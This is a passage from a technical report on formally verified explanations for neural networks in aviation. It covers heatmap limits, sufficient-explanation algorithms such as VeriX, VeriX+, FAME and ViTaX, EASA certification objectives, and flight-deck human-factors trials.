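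| x1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

At −0.5 the two scores are equal and the classifier is no longer right, although the only input that changed was the one the heatmap showed as having no influence. The gradient is correct at the sample, but it does not show how far from the sample it stays correct.

A gradient can stop predicting a network's output within a short distance of the input. At 139.9 knots, the stopping-distance network has a gradient of 10 m per knot, which is correct. Extrapolating from that gradient to 140.9 knots gives 1,409 m, but the network's estimate is 689 m. Fitting a simple model would not necessarily help. A straight line fits the network's estimates at 130, 135, 140, 145 and 150 knots perfectly but misses the dip.

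Heatmaps can also leave out regions that matter because something is absent from them. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) discusses a picture of a handwritten 2. A method that picks out the most prominent segments would select parts of the white stroke. But the network also relies on some of the black background, because white pixels there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. The same problem arises with a system that reports an empty taxiway, since its answer depends on what is missing from the picture.

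Developers can test how well a heatmap matches the network's behaviour, and *FAME* (2026) mentions a standard measure for this. The test gives evidence about the inputs they tried.

### Sufficient explanations

A sufficient explanation is a set of inputs that, if held fixed, keeps the output the same however the others vary within a stated limit. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines it for classifiers. For a network with sample input x, a set S is sufficient if

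for every x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for i in S and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all other i, label(x′) = label(x)

For a network that outputs a number, the condition becomes |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ. The set of all inputs is always sufficient, because fixing every input also fixes the output. The useful explanations are therefore minimal ones, which lose the guarantee if any input is removed.

VeriX finds a minimal explanation with a verifier:

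1. Start with every input fixed at its sample value.
2. Pick an input and free it, so that it can vary by up to ε along with any inputs freed earlier.
3. Ask the verifier whether the label can change.
4. If the verifier proves that it can't, leave the input free. If it finds a counterexample, fix the input again and add it to the explanation.
5. Repeat until every input has had its turn.

For the two-input network with ε = 0.6, freeing x1 lets it range from 0.4 to 1.6 while x2 stays at 0.5. The lowest value of y is 0.9, so x1 can stay free. Freeing x2 as well allows the earlier counterexample, (1, −0.1), so x2 must be fixed and the explanation is {x2}. Fixing only x1 would not be enough, because x1 is at its sample value in the counterexample.

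With ε = 0.3, the label holds even when both inputs vary together, so the explanation is the empty set. The same sample can have three different explanations:

| ε | Minimal sufficient explanation |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Empty |
| From 0.5 to just under 1.5 | x2 |
| 1.5 or more | x1 and x2 |

All three are correct, so an explanation is incomplete without its ε. A developer could make a network seem to rely on fewer inputs by choosing a small ε.

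The explanation can also depend on the order in which the algorithm frees the inputs. Suppose a detector finds the runway if it can see either the centreline or both edge lines. If the algorithm frees the centreline first, the edge lines stay fixed and the detector still finds the runway, so the explanation is the two edge lines. If it frees the edge lines first, the explanation is the centreline alone. Both explanations are minimal, but neither describes the whole rule, and a reader who saw only the first could conclude that the centreline makes no difference. Finding the smallest explanation is usually impractical because there can be exponentially many minimal ones to compare.

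### From small networks to larger ones

Wu, Wu and Barrett included an aviation case, a network that guides a taxiing aircraft from pictures of 27 by 54 pixels. They allowed each free pixel to change by 5%. A picture has 1,458 pixels and so needs 1,458 queries, each of which can be hard to solve.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, which improves the method in two ways. First, it estimates how much each pixel could lower the winning score on its own, then frees the least influential pixels first. This made explanations up to 38% smaller on pictures of traffic signs. Second, it tries to free large batches of pixels at once, and splits a batch only if the verifier can't prove that the label holds. Together with a better order for checking rival labels, this cut the time by up to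 90% on handwritten digits. Batching needs only two queries for the whole picture if no pixel matters, but it takes more queries than testing pixels one at a time if every pixel matters.

Verifier timeouts cause a different problem. VeriX+ conservatively adds the unresolved inputs to the explanation, which can then cover much of the picture. De Palma and colleagues instead sort the inputs into three groups: those the verifier has proved it can free, those with a counterexample, and those it could not resolve. In their example of a medical classifier with nine inputs, the standard method lists inputs 6, 7 and 9, although it found a counterexample only for input 6 and timed out on the other two. The new method keeps unresolved inputs free while it tests the rest. It finds counterexamples for 6, 8 and 9 and leaves only 7 unresolved.

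This makes explanations of large networks easier to read. On a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units, the standard explanation of one picture covered much of it, while the pixels with counterexamples covered only a small part and showed a recognisable change from one digit to another. According to De Palma and colleagues, earlier methods scaled poorly beyond networks with tens of units.

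However, the guarantee does not cover the readable pixels alone. In the medical example, the verifier timed out when checking whether fixing inputs 6, 8 and 9 is enough, so the proof requires input 7 to be fixed as well. A display that showed only the inputs with counterexamples would look like a sufficient explanation, although its sufficiency has not been proved.

*FAME* instead uses faster, approximate proofs. It reports smaller explanations than VeriX+ in less time, and the first explanations of this approximate kind for a residual network that classifies small colour photographs. These explanations are still sufficient but may contain unnecessary inputs. *FAME* includes a procedure to measure how far an explanation could be from minimal, which helps a reader judge whether its size comes from the network or the proof method.

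### Explaining resistance to one particular mistake

The methods above treat all wrong labels alike, but on a taxiway, failing to detect a person is much worse than mistaking one for a vehicle. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, which lets the user choose the wrong label that matters most. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they could push the network towards that label. It then uses a binary search to find how many of the top-ranked pixels can change by ε, with the rest fixed, before the proof fails. The search needs only about 11 queries for a picture of 1,458 pixels.

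Wang and colleagues tested ViTaX on digits, letters, traffic signs and the taxiing task. They report an improvement of more than 30% in fidelity, a measure of how well an explanation matches the network's behaviour.

A ViTaX explanation means almost the opposite of a VeriX one. VeriX highlights the inputs that have to stay fixed, while ViTaX highlights inputs that can change. For the two-input network with ε = 0.4, the VeriX explanation is empty and the ViTaX explanation contains both inputs, yet both describe the same proof. With ε = 0.6, the VeriX explanation contains x2, which ViTaX has to leave out. Such pictures need clear labels when shown to a pilot or an authority.

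The ViTaX guarantee is also narrower. It rules out only the named mistake, so even with a proof that "person" can't become "nothing", "person" could still become "vehicle". This may be a good tradeoff for a safety assessment, provided the safety team chooses which mistake to rule out.

### Explanations as certification evidence

EASA wants developers' explanations to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, reveal bias and help show that there is no unintended behaviour. It gives as examples saliency maps (a kind of heatmap), local approximations and pictures of what a network's internal filters respond to. None of these methods comes with a proof. EASA calls the list illustrative, so an applicant could propose sufficient explanations instead.

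There is a good case for applying the method to explanations. Wu, Wu and Barrett argue that explanations without guarantees are unsuitable for high-risk uses because they can hide the fault a reviewer is looking for. Their example is a skin-disease classifier whose explanation includes only the lesions, even though patients with similar lesions but different skin tones get different diagnoses. A sufficient explanation would have to include skin tone if changing it within the stated limits altered the diagnosis. The method also works without the training data and produces a counterexample for each input in the explanation. An engineer can inspect these counterexamples and add them to the training set.

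An empty explanation is a local robustness proof. If a picture has no such proof because a few pixels can change the label, the explanation still shows that the network withstands changes to all the others. This resembles the DO-333 search for unintended data flow, although the result for code can cover every input, while here it covers only changes of up to ε around one picture.

The ISO/IEC warning about one input at a time therefore applies to verified explanations as much as to heatmaps. A proof shows that the listed inputs are sufficient, but a person still has to decide whether they are the right ones.

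More seriously, an explanation can be valid when the output is wrong, because VeriX explains the network's label without checking it. At 141 knots, the stopping-distance classifier outputs "long enough" for a 1,200 m runway, although the aircraft needs 1,410 m. With ε at half a knot, the verifier proves that the output stays the same from 140.5 to 141.5 knots, so the explanation is the empty set. This correctly shows that no sensor error of that size could have changed the output, but it also makes a dangerous output look more trustworthy.

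Wu, Li and colleagues found that the size of an explanation can help detect wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. The two-input network suggests why. With ε = 0.4, the explanation is empty at (1, 0.5) but contains x2 at (1, 0.1), which is closer to the point where the label changes. The difference between the scores also indicates which input is closer, with almost no computation, since y is 1 at the first input and 0.2 at the second. A monitor based on explanation size would have to outperform the score difference to justify the extra computation. It would miss the error at 141 knots, where the explanation is as small as possible.

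Tool qualification should be manageable. The last successful query lets every input outside the explanation vary, so a small qualified checker only has to confirm the proof from that query. An error elsewhere in the search could make the explanation larger than necessary, but it would still be sufficient.

EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability, so explanations can't replace missing evidence about data, generalisation or robustness. For now they seem most useful for helping developers find faults, and secondarily as supporting evidence for a certification authority.

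### Explanations on the flight deck

A function that displays explanations needs its own safety assessment. For the stopping-distance function, a missing explanation might be minor, but a misleading one could persuade the crew to accept a wrong distance. The safety team might therefore grade a misleading explanation as hazardous, like the wrong distance itself, and the display would then need Level B software. Conventional code could meet Level B, but EASA would not yet accept a network that wrote the explanations.

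Of the objectives, EXP-17, on validity, would suit a proof best. EASA gives no anticipated means of compliance for it, and "sufficient explanation" has a precise definition that a checker can confirm an explanation meets. An applicant would still have to agree with EASA that "valid" means sufficient in this sense.

Timing is a harder problem. Even at a tenth of a second per query, freeing 1,458 pixels one by one would take nearly two and a half minutes, and the aircraft may have landed by then. EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations in time-critical situations. It suggests giving explanations afterwards or teaching users in training how the system works. The developer could therefore compute explanations on the ground and use them to write the training material. If the explanations for many landings depend on the edge lines, pilots should learn to be careful when snow covers those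 lines.

A set of pixels is also only a small part of what a pilot might need. EASA says an explanation could include the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, its usual way of reasoning, the contextual elements it used, any trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. Of these, a sufficient explanation mainly covers the contextual elements. More detail may improve understanding but takes effort to absorb, so EASA expects designers to balance these effects.

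Neither a proof nor greater trust can establish whether a person understands an explanation or makes better decisions with it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* describes trust as closely linked to explainability, but EASA lists explainability as one of several influences on trust, including experience, training and the system's reliability. EASA also points out that an explanation warning of a malfunction should not increase trust. In its 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA recognises that people can trust a system too much as well as too little.

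Human-factors trials could measure the decisions themselves. Suppose the stopping distance is wrong on 2.5% of landings and a trial compares crews with and without explanations. The figures below are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right estimates that crews accept | 85% | 95% |
| Wrong estimates that crews accept | 40% | 60% |
| Correct decisions overall | 84.4% | 93.6% |
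| Wrong estimates accepted per 10,000 landings | 100 | 150 |

The explanations improve the overall score by about nine percentage points but make the dangerous outcome 50% more common. A trial that reported only the overall score, or only asked pilots whether they found the explanations helpful, would not reveal that increase.

Detecting a difference like the one between 40% and 60% would require roughly 100 wrong estimates per group. At the natural error rate, that would mean 4,000 landings per group, so researchers would have to introduce faults in a simulator. They should also record how long crews take to decide, and vary the crews' workload and experience, which EASA expects to affect how much explanation people can use.

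An applicant can submit the results under existing flight-deck rules. For large aeroplanes, CS 25.1302 requires a design that helps prevent crew errors and lets the crew manage those that still occur. EASA considers the rule a valid starting point for Level 1 systems. It also accepts that nobody can predict the probability of a crew error, so the trial would support a judgment about the design rather than supply a number for the safety assessment. The planted faults should include cases like the 141-knot example, where the explanation is valid but the answer is wrong.
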